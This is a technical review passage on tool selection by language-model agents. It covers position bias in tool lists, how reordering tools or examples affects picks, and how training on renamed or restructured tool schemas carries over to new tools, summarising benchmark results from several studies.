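Huang and colleagues compared Hammer 2.0 7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model its developers trained it from. On the BFCL items with several functions, Hammer scored 75.0% to Qwen's 72.4% on the user-contributed set and 93.5% to Qwen's 94.0% on the other. When the researchers added more tools of the same category to a set of ToolBench tasks, Hammer's success rate fell from 60.0% to 51.5% and Qwen's from 50.0% to 38.0%. Hammer did somewhat better in three of these four comparisons, but it still made more errors when the tool list was longer. Its training differed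 from Qwen's in more than the masking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of masking.

Chen and Yuille change the names instead of hiding them. During training they rename a tool in the prompt and in both calls of the pair, and they switch between two formats for writing calls. They sometimes also insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the conversation. The right decision stays the same throughout. Their reason is that the margin between two calls has two parts:

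$$\Delta = \big[G(u^+) - G(u^-)\big] + \big[H(\phi, u^+) - H(\phi, u^-)\big]$$

G is the part of the score that depends on the decision u, and H is the part that depends on how that decision is written in a particular form φ. For example, H might be high for `get_weather` merely because the name is familiar. If every training pair uses the same names and format, DPO can reduce the loss by changing H alone, and the model learns to prefer a string of characters. If the form varies between updates, the changes in H tend to cancel out while the changes in G accumulate. This account is idealised, because a real model's score doesn't divide cleanly into G and H, and the changes in H cancel only if the chosen forms don't share a bias.

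The experiments support this view. Leaving out the renaming and the format changes lowered the 2B model's score on the ordinary StableToolBench tasks only from 90.9% to 88.5%, but lowered it from 85.5% to 75.3% on versions with altered names, formats and other details. For Gemma 3 4B, the drops were 0.7 and 11.6 points. Testing only on the ordinary tasks would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the variations. Chen and Yuille removed the renaming and the format changes together, so their results don't show how much the names matter by themselves.

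## Whether changing the order of tools or examples corrects wrong picks

Any developer can try reordering a prompt, whereas renaming tools during training requires access to the model's weights. Order affects which tools models call. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of the same function, it called the copy at the top of the list on 80.2% of items and the other on 13.6%. But when Chen moved the correct tool to the top of the list in 900 tasks, the models made the same number of correct picks as before. The two results are compatible if order mainly matters when a model would otherwise be about equally likely to call either tool, and doesn't reliably favour the correct one.

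### How strongly models favour a position

The figures for GPT-4.1 understate its preference because it could call both copies. It called at least one copy with correct arguments on 81.0% of the 258 items, so it must have called both on 12.8% and only the lower copy on 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B called the top copy correctly on 76.7% of items and the lower copy on none. The names of the copies ended in 1 and 2, so if the numbers followed the order of the list, some of the preference for the top copy may be a preference for the name ending in 1.

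Wang made the model call exactly one of two tools and ran every pair in both orders. The order gap is how often a model picks a tool when that tool is listed first, minus how often it picks the same tool when listed second. It ranges from 100 points, if the model always picks the first tool, to -100, if it always picks the second. With identical listings, the gap was 72 points for both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, so each picked the first tool in 86% of trials. In the applications that Wang held back for a final run, the gap was 65 points for nano (three applications) and 35 points for mini (two applications).

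Models differ in whether they favour the top tool. In Wang's earlier exploratory experiment, which used two neutral descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models picked the top tool in 80–97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21%. Moving a tool to the top would therefore raise its share of calls with GPT-5.4-mini and lower it with Claude.

The same kind of bias appears with longer lists. Blankenstein and colleagues rotated lists of five interchangeable tools and measured two distances from an even split, which the table shows separately. If one position received all the surplus calls, a distance of 0.5 would mean that it got 70% of all calls instead of 20%.

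| Model | Distance across positions | Distance across tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |

In most groups of tools, a model strongly preferred either one tool or one position, and only occasionally both. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool stands out. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent that always called the same tool would call it equally often in every position as the list rotated, and its measured position preference would be 0. A better test is to vary how much the tools differ and see whether the order effect shrinks as the differences grow.

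### What happens when one tool is better

Wang's trials allow that comparison. The table gives the order gap, in points, for several kinds of pairs. A positive gap means a bias toward the top tool, and a negative gap means a bias toward the bottom one.

| Difference between the two tools | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical listings) | +72 | +72 |
| Neutral filler text only | +47 | +78 |
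| One lacks the region or language the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One asks for personal data the task doesn't need | 0 | 0 |
| One has too small a numeric limit, stated in a separate field | -20 | 0 |
| The same, with praise in another field of the weaker tool | -48 | -26 |
| The same, with the limit and praise in prose | -71 | -14 |

Order made no difference when one tool lacked the necessary region or language, as expected if the capable tool had a large selection margin. When the listings are identical, only position separates the tools, so even a tiny advantage from it decides the choice.

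The last row is an exception to the tendency to pick the tool at the top of the list. GPT-5.4-nano chose between a capable tool and a praised tool whose numeric limit was too small. It picked the capable tool in about 14% of trials when that tool was at the top and in 85% when it was at the bottom. A developer who listed the capable tool first to correct wrong picks would have made them more common.

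Perhaps the praise and the limit had about equal and opposite effects on nano's choice, so the order of the tools determined the pick. That would explain the size of the gap but not its direction. The reversal also doesn't depend on praise alone, since Wang's results for the same four applications without any praise imply a gap of about -24 points. Something about comparing numbers seems to favour the later tool, at least in this model. Wang made most of these comparisons after seeing the data, so the exact sizes of their gaps are less certain than the two gaps of 72 points.

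A tool's position can affect the choice about as much as strong wording. GPT-5.4-mini picked a tool with four kinds of praise in 82% of trials when it was at the bottom, and a plain tool in 86% when it was at the top. Praise had more effect than position on nano, which picked the praised tool in 98% of trials and the plain one in 76% under the same conditions. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with promotional text in every trial, wherever it was in the list. Order had no visible effect there because the models already strongly preferred one tool, though not necessarily for a good reason.

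The effect of filler text also varied by application. Nano's gap was 47 points in the main set of applications but 5 in the three that Wang had held back, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few trials. An order that works in one part of a tool directory may therefore do nothing in another.

Chen measured attention in synthetic lists of six clearly different tools. The correct tool's attention margin was 0.045 at the top of the list, 0.027 in the middle and 0.041 at the bottom. Position affected how much attention the definition received but hardly changed accuracy, because the models picked the correct tool about 98% of the time anyway.

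### Putting the correct tool first

These experiments show that order can change which tool a model picks, but a fix has to turn wrong picks into right ones. Chen tested this on the 900 BFCL trials from the steering and attention experiments, in which three small models initially picked the correct tool 702 times and a wrong one 198 times. Chen then either moved the correct tool to the top of the list or included its definition twice.

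| Change to the prompt | Wrong picks corrected | Correct picks broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Correct tool first | 36 of 198 (18.2%) | 36 of 702 (5.1%) | 78.0% |
| Correct tool listed twice | 33 of 198 (16.7%) | 29 of 702 (4.1%) | 78.4% |

Moving the tool corrected a larger percentage of the failed trials than it spoiled of the successful ones, but there were more than three times as many successful trials, so the net gain was zero. Listing the tool twice added four successes in 900 trials.

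The 36 broken picks are more surprising. If a model gave a fixed bonus to whichever tool was at the top, moving the correct tool there could only help it and would not break a correct pick, so order affects these models in some less regular way. Moving one definition also changes what comes before every definition it passes, and nano's results show that the favoured position can depend on what the listings contain.

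Qwen2.5-7B never called the lower of two identical tools in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, but it was one of the three models for which moving the correct tool to the top had no net benefit. A strong preference between identical tools is evidently a poor predictor of what reordering will do when the tools differ.

A random shuffle could have produced the same result. If a shuffle gives the correct tool no advantage, accuracy stays about the same on average, so the shuffle must correct about as many picks as it makes wrong. Chen's comparison of repairs doesn't include a random shuffle, which would have shown whether the top position helped.

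Two other features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about agents in use. Some correct tools may already have been at the top, in which case the edit changed nothing and the recovery rate understates the effect of actually moving a tool. More importantly, most of the 198 failures come from scoring the candidate names one at a time and would not have occurred if the models had written their calls freely. Reordering might correct a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors.

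Even if this repair worked, it would require knowing the correct tool for each request in advance, and anyone who knows that can simply call the tool. The steering and attention repairs also relied on knowing the correct tool.

A developer who doesn't know which tool is correct could put the best guess first, using a retriever's ranking, for example. This helps only if the retriever ranks the correct tool first in cases where the model would otherwise pick a wrong one. When it ranks a wrong tool first, that tool gets whatever advantage the top position offers. If the retriever were reliable enough to make reordering worthwhile, the developer could instead drop the lower-ranked tools from the prompt.

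### Shuffling tools in longer tasks

Many agents do more than choose once from a short list, so it is useful to know whether order matters over a whole task. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step, the agent can either click and type or call a tool, such as one that installs an extension in a code editor. Of the 158 tools, the agent sees those relevant to the current application, in alphabetical order.

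When the researchers shuffled the tools for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.7%, a gain of about eight tasks out of 361. They call the effect of order substantial, but the breakdown by type of task suggests that little of the gain came from picking better tools.

| Tasks | Alphabetical order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| A tool could make the task more efficient (250 tasks) | 24.9% | 24.7% |
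| No tool could make it more efficient (111 tasks) | 9.9% | 18.0% |
| All tasks | 20.5% | 22.7% |

Shuffling made no difference on tasks where a suitable tool existed. All of the improvement came from tasks where no tool offered a shortcut. Jia and colleagues report that the share of those tasks the agent completed without calling any tool rose from 8.7% to 17.1%, so nearly all the extra successes came from clicking and typing. The new order may have made the agent less inclined to call a useless tool, but it can't have led the agent to a better tool in tasks it completed without tools.

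Chance may also have contributed. The improvement was about nine tasks out of 111, and the model sampled its actions at random, so two runs with the same order would differ somewhat. Which tools the agent saw mattered more than their order. When the researchers gave it all 158 tools instead of only the relevant ones, its success rate fell to 15.5%.

### The order of worked examples

Unlike tool definitions, worked examples give a model a pattern of requests and tool calls to copy. Reordering the examples could therefore affect which tool the model picks, even if reordering the definitions did not.

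Most research on example order concerns tasks other than choosing tools. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that the same examples could bring a model close to the best known results in one order and close to guessing in another. Their tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive and sorting news stories by topic.

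Li and colleagues then asked whether the order of examples in a prompt matters as much as the choice of examples. They tested GPT-5 Nano and models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on classification, general knowledge and mathematics. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, arranged every set in the same ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. This let them compare how much accuracy varied when only the order changed with how much it varied when only the examples changed.

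The average standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points when the order of the examples changed and 2.25 points when the examples themselves changed, so the choice of examples mattered only about 14% more than their order. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2 points usually means a difference of about 6 points between the best and the worst. That is much less than the swings in the early work on GPT-3, but enough to change the ranking of two similar prompts. On open-ended problems, mainly in mathematics, the choice of examples mattered 46% more than their order. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more.

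A developer can search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 practice questions and kept the most accurate one. On new questions from the same source, the chosen order reached about 99% of the best order's accuracy in classification and more than 95% in open-ended tasks. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better on another set than an average random order. If the same is true of tool calls, a developer would have to repeat the search whenever the kind of request changed, using new practice questions with known answers.

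The number of examples can have a much larger effect. Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, gave Llama-3.2-3B zero to five examples along with a tool's documentation, and tested it on 50 tasks each for programming interfaces, database queries, web navigation and the command line.

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 27% | 35% | 41% | 43% | 46% | 47% |

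The gains varied widely around this average. With five examples, success rose from 26% to 64% on database queries and from 2% to 38% on programming interfaces, but only from 50% to 54% on command-line tasks and from 30% to 32% on web navigation. On programming interfaces, a single example raised success to 24%.

Much of this gain probably came from learning how to write a call rather than which tool to choose. With five examples, all 31 remaining failures on programming interfaces were format errors. When Kumar put structural errors into two of the five examples, success on programming interfaces fell from 38% to 14%, but success on database queries fell only from 64% to 56%. Kumar didn't vary the order of the examples or measure tool selection separately.

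Correct examples can lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the order of examples fixed and changed their content. In one test, they reversed the meaning of positive film reviews by changing "can" to "can't" and updated the labels to match. The edited examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, in some cases below the level with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversal as part of the pattern and applies it to new reviews that only look similar. A set of correct tool calls might mislead an agent in the same way if most of them showed unusual exceptions, and reordering them would leave those exceptions in the prompt.

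None of these studies tests whether the order of worked tool calls changes which tool a model picks. A direct test would rearrange only the examples and count how often the model names the correct tool. It would also need to rearrange the tool definitions separately, because models might copy the last example or favour the first definition, and changing both orders at once would mix the two effects. The results from classification and mathematics are a reason to try several orders, but they are not evidence that any order would correct wrong picks.

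### What a random order achieves

If the best position is unknown, a developer can randomise the order of the tools for each request. Suppose being first adds 0.3 to a tool's score and the list contains only `get_weather`, which reports current conditions, and `get_forecast`. Without the bonus, `get_weather` scores 1.7 and `get_forecast` scores 1.6 for a question about tomorrow's rain. For a question about the current temperature, they score 1.8 and 1.6. The table adds the bonus to whichever tool is first.

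| Request | Correct tool | Scores with `get_weather` first | Scores with `get_forecast` first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Paris tomorrow? | `get_forecast` | 2.0 to 1.6 (wrong) | 1.7 to 1.9 (right) |
| How warm is it in Paris now? | `get_weather` | 2.1 to 1.6 (right) | 1.8 to 1.9 (wrong) |

Each cell gives the score of `get_weather` first, then that of `get_forecast`. Either fixed order gets one request right and the other wrong. A random order gets each request right half the time, so average accuracy is still 50%, but the errors become intermittent. This could help an agent that checks its results and retries, but it also makes errors harder to reproduce and investigate.

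Asking the model in both orders and averaging the scores would remove the effect of position. This would correct the tool choice for the question about the current temperature, because `get_weather` scores higher without the position bonus. The wrong choice for the question about tomorrow would remain, because the model still rates `get_weather` slightly higher and averaging gives it no new information about which tool fits.

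Random order makes the distribution of calls fairer. If two providers offer identical tools with identical listings, random order puts each one first in half the requests, so each gets half the calls, however strongly the model favours a position. For this reason, Wang recommends that tool directories randomise or rotate their listings, though nobody tested this in a complete directory.

Changing the order of tools can't remove a preference for a particular tool. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated distances across tools from fully rotated lists, so the values, from 0.249 to 0.370, measure the bias that remains after position effects even out. Their remedy, drawing a tool at random from a filtered list, reduced bias toward both particular tools and particular positions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the distance across tools fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the distance across positions from 0.422 to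 0.079.

Sound measurement also requires balanced orders. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a new description attracts calls, but always lists the tool with that description first. Whenever Qwen2.5-7B made a correct call, it would choose that tool, even if the description had no effect. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by running every pair in both orders, and Blankenstein and colleagues by rotating their lists. Rotation puts every tool in each position once, but it mostly keeps the same tools next to each other, so it could miss effects of neighbouring tools. Blankenstein and colleagues found little difference between rotated and fully random orders with GPT-3.5, as no tool's share of the calls changed by more than about ten percentage points.

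Developers can also reduce the effect of order by making the relevant difference between the tools easier to see. In Wang's trials with numeric limits, describing the tools in separate fields without praise, instead of in prose with praise, narrowed nano's order gap from -71 to -20 points and mini's from -14 to 0. Unlike shuffling, this also raised the share of correct picks.

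## Whether trained preferences carry over to new tools and formats

Besides reordering tools, developers often rename one, split it in two, or merge a dozen into a single tool with a menu of operations. The underlying code still does the same things, so a model that has learned to choose tools by reading their definitions should do about as well after these changes, while one that has learned to write certain names in response to certain requests should do worse. Most training studies can't show which of these a model has learned, because they test it on the same tool schema (the division of possible actions into tools, names and arguments) used in training.

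### One set of actions in 32 schemas

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the tasks fixed and rewrite the tools. Their simulated environment has 168 actions in 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation, and 2,748 requests that each take one to six actions. They apply nine kinds of rewriting to the original ("native") schema to produce 31 others.

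One native tool is `set_thermostat`, which takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. The table shows how an agent would heat the upstairs to 21 degrees in six of the schemas.

| Schema | What the agent has to call |
|---|---|
| Native | `set_thermostat` with zone "upstairs", mode "heat" and temperature 21 |
| Fully merged | `execute`, the only tool in the domain, with operation "set_thermostat" and fields such as `set_thermostat::zone` |
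| Split by mode | `set_thermostat_mode_heat` with zone and temperature |
| Transaction | `begin_set_thermostat`, then one call to write each argument, then `commit_set_thermostat` |
| Reference resolution | a resolver that turns "upstairs" into a handle, then `set_thermostat` with that handle |
| Schema discovery | `list_methods` to find out what exists, then `invoke` with the method's name and arguments |

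To check that a schema is equivalent, a program takes the correct actions for a task, translates them into calls in the new schema, runs those calls and converts them back into native actions. The schema passes only if the result matches the original actions. About 50,000 of these checks found three programming errors before the researchers tested any models, and none afterwards.

Equivalent schemas allow the same actions, but some require more calls. The average request needs 2.8 actions with 2.4 arguments each. The transaction schema requires one call to open each action, one for each argument and one to commit the action, so the average request takes about 12 calls instead of three. Part of any loss on that schema comes from the extra calls.

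An attempt succeeds only if the agent carries out exactly the right actions with the right arguments. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the environment rejects it with an error message, and the agent can try again. The scores therefore measure success on the whole task, of which picking the right tool is only one part.

### How much the schema matters

Across eleven models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. That range reflects differences between models as well as between schemas, so variation within a single model better shows the effect of the schema. The success rates of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 percentage points between equivalent schemas.

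No schema suits every model. The fully merged tool can take its arguments in three ways. The flat version has an optional field for every argument of every operation. The nested version has one shared object for all arguments. The union version has a separate object for each operation, and the agent selects an operation by filling in its object.

| Model | Native | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
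|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |

Gemma-4-12B works well only with the union version, which is the worst version for Qwen3-4B. A developer who tests only one of these models could choose a format that works poorly for the other.

Smaller edits had little effect. Nesting a tool's arguments, reordering them or deleting all descriptions changed success by at most 4 points in each of the nine open models. Replacing names with strings such as `fn_1748c5` lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success by 27 points, but no other model's by more than 3. Names and descriptions here contain largely the same information, so most models need only one of them. Descriptions matter more when names are less informative, as in the BFCL tools, where deleting descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success by 23 points.

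Many of the failures on the merged schema were correct actions written in the wrong form. The environment rejected about two thirds of Qwen3-4B's calls, usually because the model called a native tool such as `set_thermostat` directly when the only tool available was `execute`. When the researchers ran such calls as the corresponding native actions, success rose by 38 points to about 74%, close to the native score.

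How operations are grouped into tools affects whether a model finds the right one. Liu and colleagues merged all 168 operations into 12 tools with uninformative names. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 66% of tasks when each tool held the operations of one domain and on 23% when the operations were mixed at random. Giving the domain tools meaningful names raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

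### Prompting and training on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues then tried four fixes on Qwen3-4B. The first added a short prompt instruction on how to call tools in the current schema. The second, constrained decoding, blocks any first call that doesn't fit the schema. The other two were SFT on correct call sequences and RL on the model's own attempts. Both training methods used the same 2,000 requests from eight of the domains, either in the native schema alone or rotating through seven schemas, including the native, fully merged, transaction, reference resolution and schema discovery formats.

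The table gives the untrained model's success and the change in percentage points from each repair. The training results are averages of three runs.

| Schema | Untrained | Instruction | Constrained decoding | SFT, native only | SFT, seven schemas | RL, native only | RL, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | – | 0 | +2 | -8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
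| One merged tool per domain | 66% | +1 | -2 | -26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Fully split | 76% | 0 | 0 | +5 | -6 | +6 | +5 |
| Split by numeric range | 76% | +1 | -4 | -9 | -7 | +5 | +5 |
| Nested arguments | 77% | +1 | +1 | +2 | -8 | +6 | +4 |
| Domain added to each name | 70% | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +7 | +6 |
| No descriptions | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 | -10 | +4 | +3 |
| Reordered arguments | 78% | +1 | 0 | +2 | -8 | +6 | +4 |
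| Transaction | 28% | +6 | -11 | -10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | +3 | +7 | -13 | -4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | +45 | +2 | -5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

On the two schemas where a short explanation is enough, the instruction on how to call the tools helped far more than RL in the native format. It raised schema discovery from 7% to 52%, compared with 13% for native-only RL, and fully merged from 36% to 64%, compared with 47%. The instruction barely helped with transactions, where the agent has to carry a handle correctly through a long series of calls.

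Constrained decoding helped with the fully merged schema because it prevented calls to tools that didn't exist. It raised the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74% on that schema but lowered Qwen3.5-4B by 12 points.

RL on seven schemas gave the best results overall, with 79% on the fully merged schema and 75% on schema discovery. Almost all of its advantage over native-only RL came from formats that the untrained model handled badly, so the result is mainly evidence about learning how to call tools. The fully merged schema has only one tool for the domain, so any call to `execute` would count as correct under function-name accuracy, even though the model makes the real choice in an argument to that call.

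### Why SFT lost accuracy on other schemas

SFT in the native schema lowered scores by 26 points when each domain had one merged tool and by 13 points on reference resolution. SFT on seven schemas lowered scores on the native schema by 8 points, even though it was one of the seven. That drop is an average over four runs that differed only in their random seeds, and their scores on the native schema ranged from 42% to 84%. The untrained model scored 77%, so at least one run beat it.

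Part of the damage came from the wording of the training requests. The demonstrations used short template sentences, while the test requests had a median length of 80 words and included irrelevant remarks. The researchers repeated the training using the same tool calls paired with conversational requests, then tested the models on ten schemas in the four domains left out of training.

| Demonstrations | Template requests | Conversational requests |
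|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.7% | 68.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.9% | 71.1% |
| 2,000 | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| 4,000 | 60.7% | 69.1% |

Training on 500 conversational examples worked better than training on 4,000 template ones, so a developer whose fine-tuned model has become worse at picking tools might do better to rewrite the training requests than to collect more.

RL used the same template requests and caused no such losses in the main comparison. A likely reason is that SFT always pushes the model toward one exact sequence of calls, even on tasks it already completes in its own way, whereas RL doesn't change the model when all its attempts at a task earn the same reward. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. RL did cause a loss when they trained on the transaction schema alone, with success on reference resolution falling from 77% to 63%.

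### What the RL repair depended on

Liu and colleagues say the repair works only if the training includes the schema, nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the environment rejects invalid calls. Their experiments support some of these conditions better than others.

The second concerns a penalty that many RL recipes include, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. In an earlier version of the mixed training, with six schemas, schema discovery reached 75% without the penalty and only 25% with a small one. The model starts at 7% on schema discovery, so it evidently has to change a lot to improve. On the transaction schema, where it starts at 28%, the penalty made little difference when the model trained on that schema alone (77% without it, 74% with it). When RL started from a model that had already had mixed SFT, schema discovery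 reached 75% despite the penalty.

The first condition has exceptions. SFT on transactions alone raised the fully merged schema from 37% to 75%, although the model had never trained on that schema. RL on transactions alone, with the small penalty, raised schema discovery from 7% to 49%. The gain in schema discovery vanished when the environment executed invalid calls instead of rejecting them, but it didn't depend on whether the rejections came with an explanation. The transaction schema itself reached 76% without any rejections, so in this comparison rejections mattered for carrying the improvement over to another schema but weren't needed to repair the trained one. Most of these variations were run only once, so the exceptions may not be reliable, but they make it hard to predict which untrained formats will benefit.

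### New combinations, new kinds of change and real tools

Gains from training carried over fairly well to new tools in a familiar format. In the four domains that Liu and colleagues left out of training, RL kept 65% of its improvement on transactions and 71% on schema discovery, while SFT kept 43% and 67%.

New formats were harder. The researchers trained another model with SFT on seven kinds of rewriting and tested it on others:

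| Test schemas | Average change from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| The trained changes | +14.6 points |
| A finer split of a numeric range than in training | +11.2 points |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 points |
| New structures that group tools by domain | +1.2 points |
| New kinds of splitting and merging | -2.4 points |

A model that has learned transactions and reference resolution separately can apply some of what it learned when a task combines them. It did not generalise in the same way to unfamiliar kinds of change. The test used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would generalise further.

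The gains also shrank on existing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four: BFCL's multi-turn tasks, AutomationBench, MCP-Atlas, and the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Schemas mattered here too: merging the tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's score on BFCL from 73% to 6%. But Qwen3-4B, trained with RL on seven schemas, gained an average of only 3 points on the trained schemas, excluding the native one, and 0.3 points on the untrained ones. On the fully merged schema, it improved by 43 points in the simulated environment, but by 21 points on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 1 point on BFCL.

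This may be partly because the benchmark software dropped invalid calls without an error message or a second try, so a model that had learned to recover from rejections couldn't use that skill. In the native schema, changes ranged from a gain of 12 points on the airline tasks to a loss of 10 on MCP-Atlas. The airline figure is hard to interpret because the trained model also played the customer.

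In a separate experiment with generated airline tasks, which training method did better depended on the test. SFT alone beat RL alone by 39.6 points on new tasks of the same kind but trailed it by 9.7 points on τ²-bench's airline tasks.

Simple checks can miss these failures. After RL on seven schemas, Qwen3-4B followed the calling rules in 97–99% of isolated one-action tests built from the benchmarks' own tools, but its performance on the tasks did not improve to match. A developer considering a new schema would learn more from about 100 real requests. In the simulated environment, each model's schema rankings from a sample of that size had an average correlation of 0.81 with the full results, compared with 0.57 for rankings from the one-action tests.

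### Familiar names on the wrong tools

General models coped well with new names in these experiments, but an agent fine-tuned on recordings from a few environments can do much worse. AgentLM-7B, one such agent, shops in WebShop, a simulated online store, through two actions called `search` and `click`. When Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, renamed them `find` and `press`, its reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. But it still earned 75.7 when the actions had neutral identifiers, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. The synonyms may have made the model more likely to output the old names, which the environment no longer accepted.

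Their experiments on BFCL are closer to tool selection. They add a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under a new name, and the request is for the better option, so the tool with the familiar name becomes the wrong choice. Ordinary RL on tool calls raised Qwen2.5-3B's full-call accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% on the unaltered items, but only from 24.2% to 29.3% on the altered ones. Replacing every name with an identifier such as `function_01` raised the trained model's accuracy on the altered items to 46.0% without further training, so familiar names caused many of the wrong picks. The newer Qwen3.5-4B hardly had this problem, scoring 84.8% on both sets after the same RL.

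Tajdini and colleagues try to train the dependence away. They show the model each request with two tool lists, one with neutral names and one in which the tools have other neutral names, a different order and an inferior copy of each tool. The training loss includes a penalty for treating equivalent tools differently:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability of action i under the altered list, and q_i is the probability of the equivalent action under the first list. If the model gives two tools probabilities of 80% and 20% under the first list but 50% each under the altered one, the penalty is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. The penalty is 0 when the two distributions are the same. It only enforces consistency, so the model still needs the ordinary reward to learn which tool is right.

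RL on the varied lists reached 51.5% accuracy on the cost and speed items without the penalty and 53.6% with it. With one training run for each method, this difference could easily be chance. The inferior copies contributed more, since accuracy was only 48.1% without them. When the researchers replaced the copies and the shuffling with a single near-duplicate tool, the model learned to rely on position. It was right 70.8% of the time when the better tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier one did.

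The final model still needs software that replaces the original names with neutral ones whenever the model runs. On the same items in a fixed order, it scored 60.5% with neutral names and 28.7% with the original ones, so training had not removed the effect of familiar names. In τ²-bench's longer conversations, the Qwen3.5-4B model with ordinary RL and the original names also earned more reward than the one with the consistency penalty, both in the original setting and under every kind of alteration.

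Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested models on tasks where a tool keeps its familiar name but its description now forbids using it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12 tools for looking up places, prices and distances. The untrained model scored 29.8 points lower on the altered tasks than on ordinary ones, and after 800 steps of SFT the gap was 50.4 points. The model trained with RL also scored lower on the altered tasks, but its gap was smaller than with SFT. This comparison may overstate the harm from SFT, because the gap can widen when a model gets better at the ordinary tasks.

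Lv and colleagues cut the gap from 50.4 points to 4.1 by altering 30% of the SFT examples. The alterations included renamed tools, reworded documentation, unexpected results and errors that no tool could fix. Changing only the names and documentation cut the gap to 14.9 points. They generated these alterations without using the test's own patterns, so training carried over to a different kind of change, which it did not for Liu and colleagues. The results probably differ because the tests require different skills. A model has to read the description to handle either renamed or forbidden tools, so practice with one can help with the other. Merging tools changes how to write a call, which practice with renamed tools doesn't teach.

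How well an agent adapts to new tools also depends on what it sees during training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on ALFWorld's 13 household tools, then renamed the tools and merged them into five. Agents trained with one-line descriptions and bare observations did well with the original tools, but their performance dropped sharply after the merger. Agents that had also received a list of the currently valid tools at every step adapted better. The list gives the new names when the agent chooses a tool, so some of the benefit comes from the prompt. But supplying the richer information only after training worked less well than supplying it throughout, so part of the benefit came from learning to use it.

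### Tools absent from training

A tool with a new function is a harder test than a familiar tool with a new name. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) builds training examples that contrast different tool lists for the same request. In one kind of pair, the first list has no useful tool and the second includes a suitable one. In the other, the first list has only a weak tool and the second adds a stronger one. If a user asks for the best New York restaurants and the kind of food each serves, a weak tool might return only a list of restaurants. The model ranks all the tools, along with the option of answering directly, and then uses whichever it ranked first.

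This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's selection accuracy from 40.5% to 90.2%. The result depended on whether the request and the correct tool had appeared in training:

| | Tool seen in training | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Request seen in training | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| New request | 91.6% | 80.6% |

With new requests, accuracy was 11 points lower for new tools than for familiar ones. With familiar requests, accuracy was slightly higher for new tools. But the four combinations of request and tool involve different kinds of choices. For example, when both were familiar, the model always had to choose a strong tool over a weak one that it had called for the same request in training. The new tools also came from the same sources as the training tools, a single dataset and GPT-4o's additions to it, so tools from an unrelated provider might be harder.

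He and colleagues conclude that models memorise tools more than they understand them. Their main evidence is that training only on examples related to the test lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 45.3% to 11.6%, while the full training set raised it to 80.3%. Two of the other three models also ended below their untrained level after training only on the related examples. But for many test requests, the related examples gave a weak tool or no tool as the right answer, because nothing better was on the list. A model that memorised the answer to each request would then fail when a better tool was available. The result therefore suggests that the models memorised pairs of requests and answers more than they memorised tools.

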